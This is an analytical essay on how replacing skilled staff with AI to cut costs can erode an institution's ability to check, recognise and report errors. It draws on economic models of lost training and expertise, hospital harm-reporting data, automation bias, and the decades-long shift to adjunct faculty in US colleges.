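# Cost-Driven AI Adoption and the Loss of Human Expertise Needed for Oversight

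## How cost-cutting can reduce an institution's ability to notice failures

Colleges, hospitals, courts and public agencies depend on skilled people whose work is expensive and hard to speed up. When money is short, managers look for a cheaper substitute, such as a part-time employee, an outside contractor or software, which since about 2023 has often meant generative AI. Cost-driven substitution is the replacement of skilled staff with a cheaper substitute, mainly to save money. It can go well, and sometimes the substitute does the job better. But skilled staff usually also notice when something has gone wrong, which is work that falls outside their contracts and that few budgets include. Oversight capacity is an institution's ability to check outputs, recognise errors, report them and act on the reports. An institution that loses this capacity while adopting AI may be running a system whose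 failures nobody is in a position to notice.

### Why staff costs keep rising

The standard account of the pressure to cut costs comes from the economist William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which divides the economy into two sectors. In one, most clearly manufacturing, new machines and methods raise output per hour year after year. In the other, the labour is itself the product. Nobody can play a half-hour horn quintet in fifteen minutes, and a teacher with twice as many pupils gives each of them less attention. Both sectors hire from the same labour market, so in the long run their wages rise together.

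If wages and factory productivity both grow by 2% a year, the factory pays 2% more for an hour of work and gets 2% more goods from it, so the cost of each item stays the same. A college also pays 2% more but gets the same hour of teaching, so the cost of that hour rises 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years, even if the college is well managed. Economists call this cost disease, or the Baumol effect. In Baumol's notation, the wage at time t is W·eʳᵗ, where r is the growth rate. An hour of labour produces a fixed amount a in the stagnant sector and a growing amount b·eʳᵗ in the progressive sector. The cost per unit is therefore W·eʳᵗ/a in the stagnant sector, which rises without limit, and W/b in the progressive sector, which stays constant.

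Baumol thought that services people will buy at almost any price, such as higher education, could absorb a growing share of income. Others could shrink into luxuries, depend on donations and taxes, or be left to amateurs. He saw an "inherent threat to quality" in relying on amateurs, who are often poor substitutes for professionals.

Analysts disagree about how much of the rise in US college costs is due to cost disease. *Explaining Increases in Higher Education Costs* (Archibald and Feldman, 2006) compared cost disease with a rival theory, that colleges raise as much money as they can and spend it, and found that cost disease fitted the data better. Andrew Gillen, an analyst at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank, argued the opposite in Education Next's *Does the Baumol Effect Explain Rising College Costs?*. He pointed out that average faculty salaries rose only 9% after inflation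 between 1970 and 2016, and that faculty pay accounted for about $570 of a $5,560 increase in spending per student between 1999 and 2015. These figures are evidence against cost disease as the main driver of spending. They are weaker evidence about staffing, because a college that responds to rising wages by hiring lower-paid teachers can also have a modest wage bill, and Gillen grants that changes in the make-up of the faculty could affect his averages. Cost disease can still affect who does the teaching a good deal, even if it explains little of what colleges charge in tuition.

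Even if AI makes services more productive, one model gives reason to doubt that AI-driven growth will end the squeeze on schools and hospitals by itself. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where taxes pay for most health care and education. In its main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. If public services grow with demand, the government deficit still worsens by nearly one percent of the economy's value added. The Baumol effect accounts for less than a tenth of that. Most of it comes from income shifting from wages to capital, which governments tax more lightly. If governments instead freeze services in real terms, the deficit shrinks. The exact figures deserve little weight because theAI scenario's level of automation is an assumption.

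American colleges were substituting long before AI arrived. Their most secure teachers have tenure, a permanent post that the college can end only for serious cause or in an emergency. Contingent faculty are college teachers without tenure or the prospect of it, whether full-time or part-time, and an adjunct is a part-time contingent teacher, whom the college usually pays by the course. Adjunctification is the long shift of college teaching from tenured and tenure-track faculty to contingent faculty. Colleges also turned to contractors. An online program manager (OPM) is a company that helps run a college's online programs, often for a share of tuition; it may recruit the students, market the program, provide technical support and help to design the courses. At least 550 colleges used one in July 2021, for at least 2,900 programs, on the count in GAO's *Education Needs to Strengthen Its Approach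 to Monitoring Colleges' Arrangements* (2022). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programs for the US Congress.)

AI is the newest substitute for experts. Daniel Greene writes in *What Does AI Do?*, an essay for the American Association of University Professors, that AI appeals to employers because it "seems to offer a way to produce expertise at scale" with fewer experts. Greene teaches at the University of Maryland and is an officer of its faculty union, so he has an obvious stake. He also thinks cost is only part of the reason. Universities announced AI institutes and AI degrees within barely a year, and he attributes that haste to a wish to look up to date to politicians, employers and better-known universities. A college's enthusiasm for AI is therefore not in itself evidence that it is replacing experts to cut costs.

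### Four steps between an error and a correction

For an institution to correct an error, someone has to check the output, recognise the error and report it, and then someone with the power to fix it has to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI as a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. It adds that the overseer needs the right information, has to notice the relevant cues and read them correctly, and must have the authority, skill and willingness to step in.

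Even with no AI involved, hospitals can fail to record, investigate or act on many cases of patient harm. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) asked hospitals what they had recorded about 266 cases in which a patient on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, was harmed during a stay. About half the cases were missing from the hospitals' own systems, according to the office's report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had definitely captured 94 of the cases. Of the 48 captured cases that reviewers had enough information to follow, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes as a result of 11.

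An earlier HHS OIG review, from 2012, helps separate failures to recognise reportable events from failures to report them. Hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of harm events. Administrators said that staff had not seen another 61% as reportable. The remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Some of the harm was a known risk of treatment and no one's mistake, so these are not error rates. Still, on this evidence, staff failed to recognise a reportable event more than twice as often as they failed to report one they recognised.

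Subject experts usually check an AI system's work because monitoring and intervention "require expert judgment" (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025). Experts are also expensive, so managers cutting costs look at their jobs first. If the experts go, fewer people remain to check the system's work. Those who stay tend to take on the work of those who left and have less time for each item, and Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI outputs quickly.

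Haste worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithms in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers both missing a problem because the machine did not flag it and following the machine when its advice is wrong. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do and when they are at the end of a shift. Better AI may therefore not make checking easier, because someone checking a system that is right 99 times in 100 has very little reason to look closely at each case.

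People can also lose skills through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a system does on its own, the less practice its human operator gets, and the less ready that operator is for the system's rare failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this point to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. The paper also raises the concern that beginners may never acquire the skills that oversight needs. It is a position paper and relies on other people's experiments. If it is right about beginners, the harm would arrive late. Professions train their future experts in junior jobs, and an employer that automates those jobs saves money immediately, while the shortage of successors appears only when the present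 experts retire.

An institution can also lose its ability to notice failures while headcount and skill stay the same, because employees may have the formal power to object but lack the standing to use it. A teacher on a one-term contract, for example, may see exactly what is wrong with a course but keep quiet in the hope of another contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several principles for human oversight, including that overriding the machine should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure them by throughput.

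### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An office produces 10,000 outputs a year, perhaps decisions on benefit claims, and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Staff check half the outputs, which contain 100 of the errors. They recognise 80% of those 100 errors and report half of the ones they recognise, so they report 40 errors and the other 160 go unreported.

The office then cuts staff and hands the work to an AI system. The remaining staff check 25% of outputs, recognise 60% of the errors in them and report 25% of those. None of the three rates has fallen by more than half, but because they multiply, the chance that an error is reported has fallen from 20% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5) to 3.75% (0.25 × 0.6 × 0.25). The consequences depend on how good the AI is.

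| Invented scenario | Errors made | In checked outputs | Recognised | Reported | Never surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts, 2% wrong | 200 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| After the cuts, AI 1% wrong | 100 | 25 | 15 | about 4 | about 96 |
| After the cuts, AI 3% wrong | 300 | 75 | 45 | about 11 | about 289 |

If the AI halves the error rate, undetected errors fall from 160 to about 96, and the public is better off even though oversight has nearly collapsed. Any error rate below about 1.7% would leave fewer undetected errors than before, so a defender of substitution can fairly say that a modest gain in accuracy makes up for a large loss of checking.

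If the error rate rises to 3%, the office makes 50% more errors, but reports drop from 40 to about 11. A manager who sees only the reports cannot tell this case from the good case, since reports fall steeply in both. Reports would return to 40 only if the AI got nearly 11% of its outputs wrong, more than five times the old error rate.

The arithmetic assumes that all errors are equally serious and all outputs are equally likely to be checked, whereas a sensible office would focus its checks on the risky cases. It also leaves out complaints from the public, which bring some errors to light. The example also ends when an error is reported, and the hospital figures suggest that many reports lead to no change.

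The number of failures an institution records can depend on how hard people look for them. The review *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* compared how often hospitals found blood clots in patients with head injuries. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they scanned only on suspicion, 15.1% in a group scanned routinely on the seventh day, and 20.7% in another group scanned twice a week. These were different patients, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in how many had clots. Routine scanning also has not reduced the number of clots that reach the lungs, so finding more problems does not necessarily prevent harm.

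Staff's willingness to report errors also affects how many are recorded. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that, across eight hospital units, detected drug error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She had expected well-led units to have fewer errors. Her explanation was that the detected error rate reflects both the errors people make and their willingness to report them. The sample is small, but it suggests that a low error count may mean either that staff make few errors or that they report few of them.

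A plan to replace skilled staff with AI therefore raises the questions of whether the AI is more accurate than the staff and whether the institution could tell if it were not. The office in the example could answer both by asking experts to re-examine a random sample of outputs, but only if it still had some experts. Some regulators do not leave staffing decisions entirely to the institution. They impose a staffing floor, a rule that sets a minimum number, share or qualification of human staff, such as a limit on the number of patients per nurse.

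### Why higher education is a useful precedent

AI has been doing this kind of work for only a few years, so we can't yet see what happens when a generation of experts retires. Colleges have been replacing secure teachers with cheaper ones for decades, under the same cost pressure, and researchers have studied the results. Teaching quality is also hard to observe from outside. A student who has learned too little statistics may not find out for years, and may never connect it with the course. Colleges therefore depend heavily on faculty to notice when a colleague's teaching is poor. Faculty have more influence over hiring, promotion and the curriculum than professionals in most large organisations, as Greene observes in the AAUP essay. As colleges rely more on adjuncts, a shrinking group of secure professors is left to do this work.

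The same essay describes how the University of Virginia's governing board tried and failed to remove the university's president, Teresa Sullivan, in 2012, in part because she doubted the financial case for massive open online courses, which were then in fashion. If such doubts can endanger a president's job, an adjunct with less standing and a one-term contract has even more reason to keep them private.

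The comparison between adjuncts and AI systems is limited because adjuncts are trained people, often with the same degrees as tenured professors, and make the kinds of mistakes people make. Decades of data on adjuncts can show what happens to checking, reporting and the training of successors when an institution hires its experts by the course, but not whether an AI system grades essays or reads scans accurately.

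## Economic models of how expertise is lost

Even an employer that foresees the shortage of experts that follows from automating junior jobs may not keep training people. Economists have an old explanation for this, which several have recently extended to AI.

### Why firms train too few experts

The economist Gary Becker distinguished training that is useful only to the firm providing it from general training, which makes a worker more productive anywhere. A firm that pays for general training may lose the worker to a rival. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano asks why Goldman Sachs would spend millions training analysts whom JPMorgan could then hire. The rival has no training costs to recover, so it can offer an analyst a wage equal to the full value of her work, and Goldman must match the offer or lose her. Either way, the analyst gets the benefit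 of the training. If she can't pay for it herself, the training may not happen, even when it is worth far more than it costs.

Juniors usually exchange work for training. Luis Rayo, who studies contracts at the Kellogg School of Management, describes the bargain from the master's side in Kellogg Insight (2026): "I'm going to pay you less than how much you produce". In Garicano's example, a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour while she learns.

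AI threatens this bargain by doing the same routine work cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior does routine work worth $70,000 a year and takes up $30,000 of a senior's time. The firm breaks even at a salary of $40,000. If AI can do the routine work for $10,000, the junior's work is worth no more than $10,000, and the break-even salary falls to minus $20,000, so the junior would have to pay the firm for the job. That might still be a good investment over a long career, but few graduates have the money.

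In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo work out when such careers survive. Their expertise leverage ratio divides the output of a fully trained worker by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.72, careers are at least as profitable as they were before AI, and training keeps a fixed length. Below it, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can end the career path. For example, a career is safe if an expert produces three times as much as the novice who just beats the AI. If the AI improves until only a better novice can beat it, and the expert produces just twice as much as that novice, the career is at risk. But if the same AI also makes the expert 50% more productive, the ratio returns to three. In this model, better AI can be good or bad for training, depending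 on how much it helps experts while it replaces beginners.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that a profession can also lose expertise while employing as many juniors as before. In its model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. Novices therefore compete to work for the best experts by accepting low wages, but wages cannot fall below zero. Novices also can't borrow money to pay an expert for a position, because a lender cannot repossess what someone has learned.

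Suppose there are as many novices as experts and each working expert needs ten novices. The best tenth of experts then train everyone. If automation cuts the need to five novices per expert, the best fifth do the training, and the average teacher is worse. Output rises immediately, since machines do the routine work better and more experts are working. Growth can then slow, because the best practices reach fewer people in each generation. Ide also finds that the opposite can happen if automation saves enough supervision time for the best experts to take on more projects, since more novices may then learn from them in total. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI is closer to the harmful case, but notes that there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go.

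### What happens when junior hiring halves

A simple model with invented numbers shows how late the loss of expertise can appear. A profession has 100 experts, and 4% of them retire each year. Employers hire four juniors a year, who qualify after eight years, so new experts exactly replace those who retire. Then employers give half the junior work to AI and hire only two juniors a year.

For eight years the number of experts stays the same, because juniors hired before the cut are still qualifying. After that, two new experts qualify each year while about four leave.

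| Years after the cut | 0 | 8 | 18 | 28 | 38 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 100 | 83 | 72 | 65 | 50 |

The stock of experts falls towards 50, which is the number of new experts per year (2) divided by the yearly retirement rate (0.04). After n years, it is 50 + 50 × 0.96ⁿ.

Recovery is also slow. If employers notice the decline in year 10, when 96 experts remain, and immediately go back to hiring four juniors a year, the first of them will not qualify until year 18, when the number of experts will have fallen to 83.

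During the first eight years, the accounts show lower costs and no loss of experts. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes "capability masking", in which managers see plausible AI output and infer that they have replaced the skill behind it. Rohde's argument is conceptual and untested in the paper, but the arithmetic suggests that this mistake could last for most of a decade in a well-run firm.

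A fall to 50 experts is a problem only if the profession needs more than 50. AI may reduce the amount of expert work, or it may increase it by producing more output to check. The formal models differ mainly in how they treat AI's effect on the amount of expert work.

### When checking costs more than it seems to be worth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the same kind of stock into a model of the whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) They give every task two costs:

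- Cost to automate = i ÷ K, where i is the difficulty of the task, from 0 to 1, and K is the available computing power.
- Cost to verify = w × t ÷ S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the stock of human experience.

Firms automate a task when the cost to automate it is below the human wage. They can afford to check the result when the cost to verify it is below a budget, B, which depends on what an error would cost them. As K grows, the cost to automate falls towards zero for every task, but nothing similar pushes down the cost to verify. Some tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and firms have a private incentive to automate them without checking the results. Catalini and colleagues call this set of tasks the Runaway Risk Zone.

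A loss of experience can push a task into that region. If the wage is 100, the delay is 2 and experience is 4, checking costs 50, which is within a budget of 60. If experience falls to 3, checking costs about 67 and the firm stops checking, although neither the task nor the AI has changed.

Experience follows the rule of the 100-expert example, without the eight-year delay:

Change in S per year = T_m + T_sim − d × S

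Here T_m is the time people spend doing routine work, T_sim is the time they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. In the long run, S settles at (T_m + T_sim) ÷ d. When AI takes over routine work, T_m falls, and so does S unless people practise more in simulation. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop.

Their other mechanism, the Codifier's Curse, affects people who are already experts. An expert who corrects an AI system's work leaves a record that developers can use to train the next system to work without her. Refusing would not help her, because another expert with similar knowledge would accept the pay. The oversight that keeps AI safe now therefore also makes the overseer's job cheaper to automate later. This is bad for the expert's salary, but it is bad for oversight only if the new system learns the ordinary corrections and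 still fails on unusual cases, which fewer people can then recognise.

The algebra in Catalini and colleagues' model is sound, but much of the conclusion is built into the assumptions. They assume that automation reduces the time people spend on routine work, and that people gain experience only through such work or simulation. The fall in experience follows almost directly. The main result also holds the wage fixed, whereas in an extension an expert's wage rises faster than her skill, so more experienced people cost more to use as checkers even though they work faster. Taken literally, the extension reverses the main result, because checking would become cheaper as the economy lost experience. The conflict seems to arise because S stands for one person's skill in the extension and for the whole economy's stock of experience elsewhere. Using separate symbols might well rescue the conclusion,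 since a shortage of experts would raise their pay whatever their individual skill.

People can also stop checking work while there are still plenty of experts. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) considers a buyer, editor or employer who receives a mixture of careful human work and cheap generated work. Inspection is worthwhile only if g × Δq is at least c, where g is how reliably an inspector can tell the two apart (from 0 to 1), Δq is the difference in their value, and c is the cost of inspecting one item. Suppose careful work is worth 100, generated work is worth 60, and an inspection costs 10. If g is 0.5, inspection gains 20 and is worthwhile. If AI output comes to look more like expert work and g falls to 0.2, inspection gains only 8, so the buyer stops inspecting.

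The buyer then pays everyone the average, which is 80 if half the work is careful. Anyone whose careful work costs 85 to produce loses money and leaves. This lowers the average, which drives out more of the careful producers. Economists call this adverse selection. It gives a young person a reason not to spend ten years learning a skill, even if an employer is willing to train her. Cao adds that a shortage of juniors will eventually mean fewer inspectors and more expensive inspections.

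Cao gives too little weight to a benign reading of his condition. The gap Δq may shrink because AI output has become nearly as good, in which case little is lost by giving up inspection. The danger arises when quality still differs but the inspector can no longer see the difference. Where errors bring penalties, as when courts sanction lawyers for citing invented cases, inspection stays worthwhile even when it is expensive. Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own equations, in which legal liability raises the budget B and with it the share of work that firms can afford to check.

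### Juniors who no longer practise

Firms may keep hiring juniors and still stop producing experts, if the juniors hand most of their work to AI. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, builds a model of this from an earlier one by Caosun and Aral, in which a manager chooses what share of a worker's tasks to give to AI. Skill changes according to:

Change in skill per year = κ × [P × (1 − u) − skill]

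A worker's skill settles at P × (1 − u), where P is her potential and u is the share of her work she delegates, so someone who delegates a quarter of her work ends up with three quarters of her potential. The speed of learning and forgetting, κ, determines how quickly her skill reaches that level. In one example, a manager who looks three years ahead chooses 26% delegation, and the worker's skill settles at 0.75. A worker who looks ten years ahead would choose 14%, and her skill would settle at 0.86. The manager's choice is rational over three years because most of the benefit of the lost skill would have come later.

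Catrinescu extends this to a firm with juniors and seniors. She assumes that juniors become seniors only by doing, without AI, the work that AI cannot yet do well. Her pipeline index measures how much of that practice remains, compared with 2022:

Pipeline index = (juniors now ÷ juniors in 2022) × (share of junior work done without AI) × (share of tasks AI does not cover now ÷ same share in 2022)

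In her main scenario, the three factors for 2035 multiply to roughly 0.36 (0.96 × 0.43 × 0.87). The firm has almost as many juniors as before but produces new seniors at about a third of the old rate. Tracking only headcount would miss nearly all of the decline, most of which comes from juniors delegating work they could still have done themselves.

Her model also accounts for AI reducing the need for seniors. In the long run the firm needs about a quarter fewer, but the pipeline can sustain only 37% of the original number. The firm runs short of seniors in 2032. By 2035 the shortage reduces its output by 1.5%, and by 2050 the reduction is about 9%.

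As a remedy, she proposes giving juniors a fifth of the uncovered work to do without AI. This raises the pipeline index for 2035 from 0.36 to 0.59 and keeps the number of seniors within 2% of what the firm needs until 2050. The work is worse in the meantime, and in 2035 the firm loses 4.1% of its output with the remedy, compared with 1.5% without it. By 2050 it loses 4.7% with the remedy and 9.1% without it. A manager who expects to leave within a few years would reject the remedy, and one who doubts forecasts for 2050 might too.

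The exact dates deserve little confidence. Catrinescu says that junior hiring reaches its low point in 2027 because of the adoption curve she put in. Her model also keeps seniors' skill constant, which makes the losses look smaller than her own skill equation implies. And it assumes that juniors learn nothing from work they do with AI, which she calls the sharpest question the paper leaves open. A junior who uses AI and has to answer for its mistakes may be learning where it fails, which is much of what an overseer needs to know.

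### Expertise as a shared resource

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, applies the poaching problem to a whole profession. He compares its pool of experts to a common pasture. A firm that cuts a junior post keeps all the savings, while the loss is shared by every employer that might later have hired the resulting expert. Lovett also argues that skill in directing AI cannot replace deep knowledge of a subject, because a person needs that knowledge to judge whether the output is right. He calls this dependence the Validation Tether.

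Lovett's paper has no equations. He treats it as established that people can perform well with AI without gaining the ability to perform alone, but presents the depletion of whole professions as a prediction. He expects depletion only where AI does the tasks on which beginners used to learn, schools cannot easily teach the same things, and employers draw on a common pool. He thinks nursing and the building trades are less exposed because beginners learn them through physical practice. He also assumes that AI will continue to need human oversight.

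The comparison with a pasture is imperfect because nobody pays for grass on common land, whereas firms pay experts salaries, which rise when experts are scarce. The analogy works better for benefits that nobody buys, such as a regulator's ability to find someone who understands the systems it inspects, or a hospital's ability to call on outside specialists in a crisis.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar formally model the idea of a shared stock in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). When people work something out for themselves, they also add to the general knowledge that others use. AI that gives good personal advice reduces their reason to make the effort. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), which appraises the model and shares Lovett's title, explains that if effort falls steeply enough when AI is available, society can settle into a state with little general knowledge.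 In the model, more accurate AI does not always make people better off.

The appraisal objects that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge itself, an assumption hardest to defend in fields where a machine can check the answers. It also cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Catrinescu reports a much steeper fall in new questions, from over 200,000 a month in 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025. She adds that the decline began before language models, as search engines and documentation improved. Many of the missing questions may also have repeated ones already answered, so the fall in knowledge is probably smaller than the fall in questions.

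### What nobody has measured

Ide, Garicano and Rayo, Acemoglu and colleagues, and Catalini and colleagues (in their core model) all derive results from stated assumptions. Cao builds a broader argument around a small formal model. Catrinescu proves some general propositions but gets her dates and percentages from simulation. Lovett and Rohde offer conceptual arguments. A proof shows that expertise would be lost if the assumptions held. Whether this is happening, and how fast, depends on quantities that mostly have not been measured.

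For Acemoglu and his co-authors, the crucial parameter is how much effort people give up when good AI advice is available. The appraisal calls it pivotal and unmeasured. Catrinescu lists three such parameters in her model: how fast AI companies learn to do work that now needs judgement, how much a firm's own AI learns from its seniors' corrections, and what share of skilled work is specific to one firm. Varying that share from 10% to 80% moves the loss in 2035 from nothing to about 8% of output, but the pipeline index hardly changes. Within her model, the weakening of training is therefore a more robust result than the size of the output loss. Catalini and colleagues assume that the number representing the extra risk from having AI check AI is much greater than one, but they don't estimate it.

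### Whether pay, faster learning or AI checkers would solve the problem

Economists might object that scarcity corrects itself. As experts become rare, their pay rises, so more people want to train and firms gain more from keeping the people they trained. This has surely limited many past shortages. But in the 100-expert example, pay would start to rise only when numbers began to fall, and the extra experts would arrive eight years after that. Ide's model provides a stronger reply. In it, automation makes expertise more valuable and novices want elite training more than ever, but they can pay for it only with routine labour, which has lost its value. This reply is weaker where students already borrow to pay for professional training, and would be weaker still if employers could require trainees to stay or repay the cost. Catrinescu holds wages fixed, so her results don't bear on the objection.

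AI might also teach people faster. Catalini and colleagues are hopeful about simulated practice, which could give a trainee more rare cases in a month than a job offers in years. But they note that if people can simulate a task perfectly, AI can learn to do it too, so simulation is least useful for the work that will most need human judgement. A tool could also hide its answer until the junior has tried the problem alone. Catrinescu acknowledges that her model cannot represent this because it treats practice and production as the same activity, so it may make her remedy look more expensive than it needs to be.

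Faster training alone raises the long-run stock of experts only modestly. If training in the example took four years and experts retired at the same age, each would work about 29 years on average, up from 25. With two juniors a year, the stock would be 58 instead of 50. Faster training helps mainly by making it cheaper to take on more juniors and quicker to recover from a mistake.

The most serious challenge to all these models is that AI may do the checking. Catalini and colleagues agree that firms will try it, because the cost of an AI check falls with the price of computing while experts stay expensive. But they worry about shared blind spots, because an AI checker with the same design or training data as the system it checks is likely to accept that system's errors.

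Suppose an AI system makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a second system catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all 200, it misses 20. If half come from a blind spot that both systems share, it catches 90 and misses 110. The firm may believe that only about 10 remain, because the 100 errors from the blind spot never appear in its records.

Yet missing 110 of the 200 errors may still be an improvement. The overstretched staff in the previous section's example checked a quarter of outputs and recognised 60% of the errors in them, so they would miss 170. People who trained together also share blind spots. Catalini and colleagues are right that an AI checker can create false confidence, but they do not show that it is worse than the human checking a cost-cutting institution would provide. A checker with a different design would reduce the overlap in blind spots, as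 would a test with a definite answer, such as running a program or verifying a proof. The risk is greatest where errors take years to come to light.

Human experts would then be most useful for finding errors that both systems miss, which may not take many experts. A random audit of 1,000 outputs can estimate a 2% error rate to within about one percentage point, whether the system has produced a hundred thousand outputs or ten million. This weakens the claim that human checking must grow in step with AI. However, an audit catches few of the individual errors, so it is not enough where a single error can kill a patient. Auditors must also know the work well enough to recognise an error that two AI systems have missed, and in most of these economic models people learn that by doing the junior jobs that firms are now automating.

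## What the shift to part-time faculty did to teaching and to the academic workforce

The models in the last section predict that a profession will run short of experts if employers stop paying for the work that trains them. Over four decades, American colleges shifted toward cheaper adjunct teachers. This section examines how that shift affected students and the supply of scholars.

### How large the shift was

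The share of US college faculty in full-time tenured or tenure-track posts fell from 53.1% in autumn 1987 to 31.8% in autumn 2023, according to *Data Snapshot* (Colby, 2025), an AAUP summary of federal figures. The 1987 figure is a survey estimate and the 2023 figure comes from a census of colleges, but a 21-point fall is much too large for this difference in method to explain.

Since at least 2002, colleges as a group have expanded their faculties, filling nearly all the additional positions with people who are not eligible for tenure.

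| Type of post | 2002 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, tenured or tenure-track | 367,779 | 375,418 | +2% |
| Full-time, contingent | 140,476 | 232,154 | +65% |
| Part-time | 476,462 | 573,500 | +20% |
| Graduate students who teach or do research | 235,633 | 329,912 | +40% |

The shift to part-time faculty mostly happened by 2002. Part-timers made up 33% of faculty in 1987, 48% in 2002 and 49% in 2023. Using surveys by CUPA-HR, an association for college human resources staff, Johnson and Fuesting (2026) also find that the adjunct share has barely changed since 2014–15.

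Headcounts exaggerate how much teaching shifted to contingent faculty, because many part-timers teach only a course or two. In 2015 contingent faculty held about 70% of teaching posts nationwide, but GAO's *Contingent Workforce* (2017) found that they taught 45% to 54% of courses at four-year public colleges in three states. Part of the gap exists because the national figure includes two-year colleges, which rely most heavily on contingent faculty. Colby puts the contingent share of faculty at 83% in two-year colleges and 51% in leading research universities.

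### What a college saves on each course

Johnson and Fuesting put median adjunct pay at $3,498 for a typical three-credit course. The AAUP's *Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026) gives an average of $4,093.

How much a college saves by replacing a professor with a part-timer depends on which parts of the professor's job are counted. GAO compared pay per course at public colleges in North Dakota and Ohio. Part-time contingent teachers earned about 75% less than full-time tenure-track faculty when all of the professors' pay was counted, and about 60% less when only their pay for teaching was counted. At those ratios, if a part-timer earns $4,000 a course, a professor costs $16,000, of which $10,000 is for teaching. The college saves $12,000, half of it by no longer paying for research, advising and committee work. These figures are rough because the ratios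 are about a decade old and come from only two states. The non-teaching work includes much of the oversight described earlier, such as reviewing colleagues and revising the curriculum. Two thirds of the colleges in Johnson and Fuesting's data expect only teaching from adjuncts, and another 22% expect or encourage extra work but don't pay for it.

Benefits widen the cost gap between full-time and part-time teachers. A college spends on average about $15,000 a year on medical insurance and $13,300 on retirement for each full-time teacher it covers. According to the AAUP, nearly 70% of colleges that pay part-timers by the course provide neither benefit. Assuming six courses a year, these colleges save roughly another $4,700 per course.

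Colleges did not always keep what they saved by hiring part-time faculty. *Trade-offs of Increasing Contingent Faculty*, from the American Institutes for Research, summarises two of the organisation's studies covering 2003 to 2013. At the four-year colleges that shifted most heavily to part-timers, faculty compensation fell by 9% at public colleges and 25% at private ones. Public colleges seem to have spent the money on administration and maintenance. At private colleges, benefits for all employees absorbed part of it. Only community colleges, which mostly offer two-year degrees, cut teaching costs without spending more elsewhere. This does not fit easily with the idea that cost disease forced colleges to replace full-time faculty with part-timers, since some colleges evidently had other uses for the money.

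### Whether students do worse

The students of adjuncts are hard to compare with the students of professors because colleges have no common exams, teachers mark their own students, and students choose their teachers. Economists have found several ways around these problems, but their results don't agree.

In *Do Tenured and Tenure-Track Faculty Matter?*, Ehrenberg and Zhang (2004) studied whole colleges rather than individual classes. They followed 734 four-year colleges, mostly through the 1990s, to see whether a college's graduation rate changed when its mix of faculty changed. Comparing each college with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between colleges, such as prestige. They also adjusted for entering students' test scores and the share of students from poorer families.

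A rise of 10 percentage points in the part-time share of faculty was associated with a fall of 1.4 points in the share of students who graduated within five or six years. The fall was 2.7 points at public colleges and 0.7 at private ones. It was 3.0 points at public master's-level universities, which concentrate on teaching and award few doctorates. At those universities, a 10-point rise in the share of full-time faculty off the tenure track was associated with a 4.4-point fall in the graduation rate.

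Colleges in financial trouble may hire adjuncts while cutting other things, and those cuts could be what harms students. Ehrenberg and Zhang's results hardly changed when they controlled for spending per student, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out every such cause. They found little or no effect on whether students finished their first year or returned for a second. If the harm is real, it either builds up later or consists partly of students who graduate late. They also tested a common defence of such hiring, that it frees professors for research. At doctoral universities, a larger share of full-time contingent faculty was not associated with more outside research money per professor.

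Their numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a college saves for each student who no longer graduates on time. Suppose a public master's-level university has 300 full-time faculty and admits 1,000 students a year. It replaces 30 assistant professors with lecturers, each of whom costs $6,596 less at 2003–04 salaries, saving about $198,000 a year. On the 4.4-point estimate, 44 fewer students in each entering class graduate on time, or one for every $4,500 saved. The real saving is probably larger, because lecturers often teach more and bigger classes, and some of the 44 will graduate later. Even so, the trade seems bad for everyone except those managing the university's budget.

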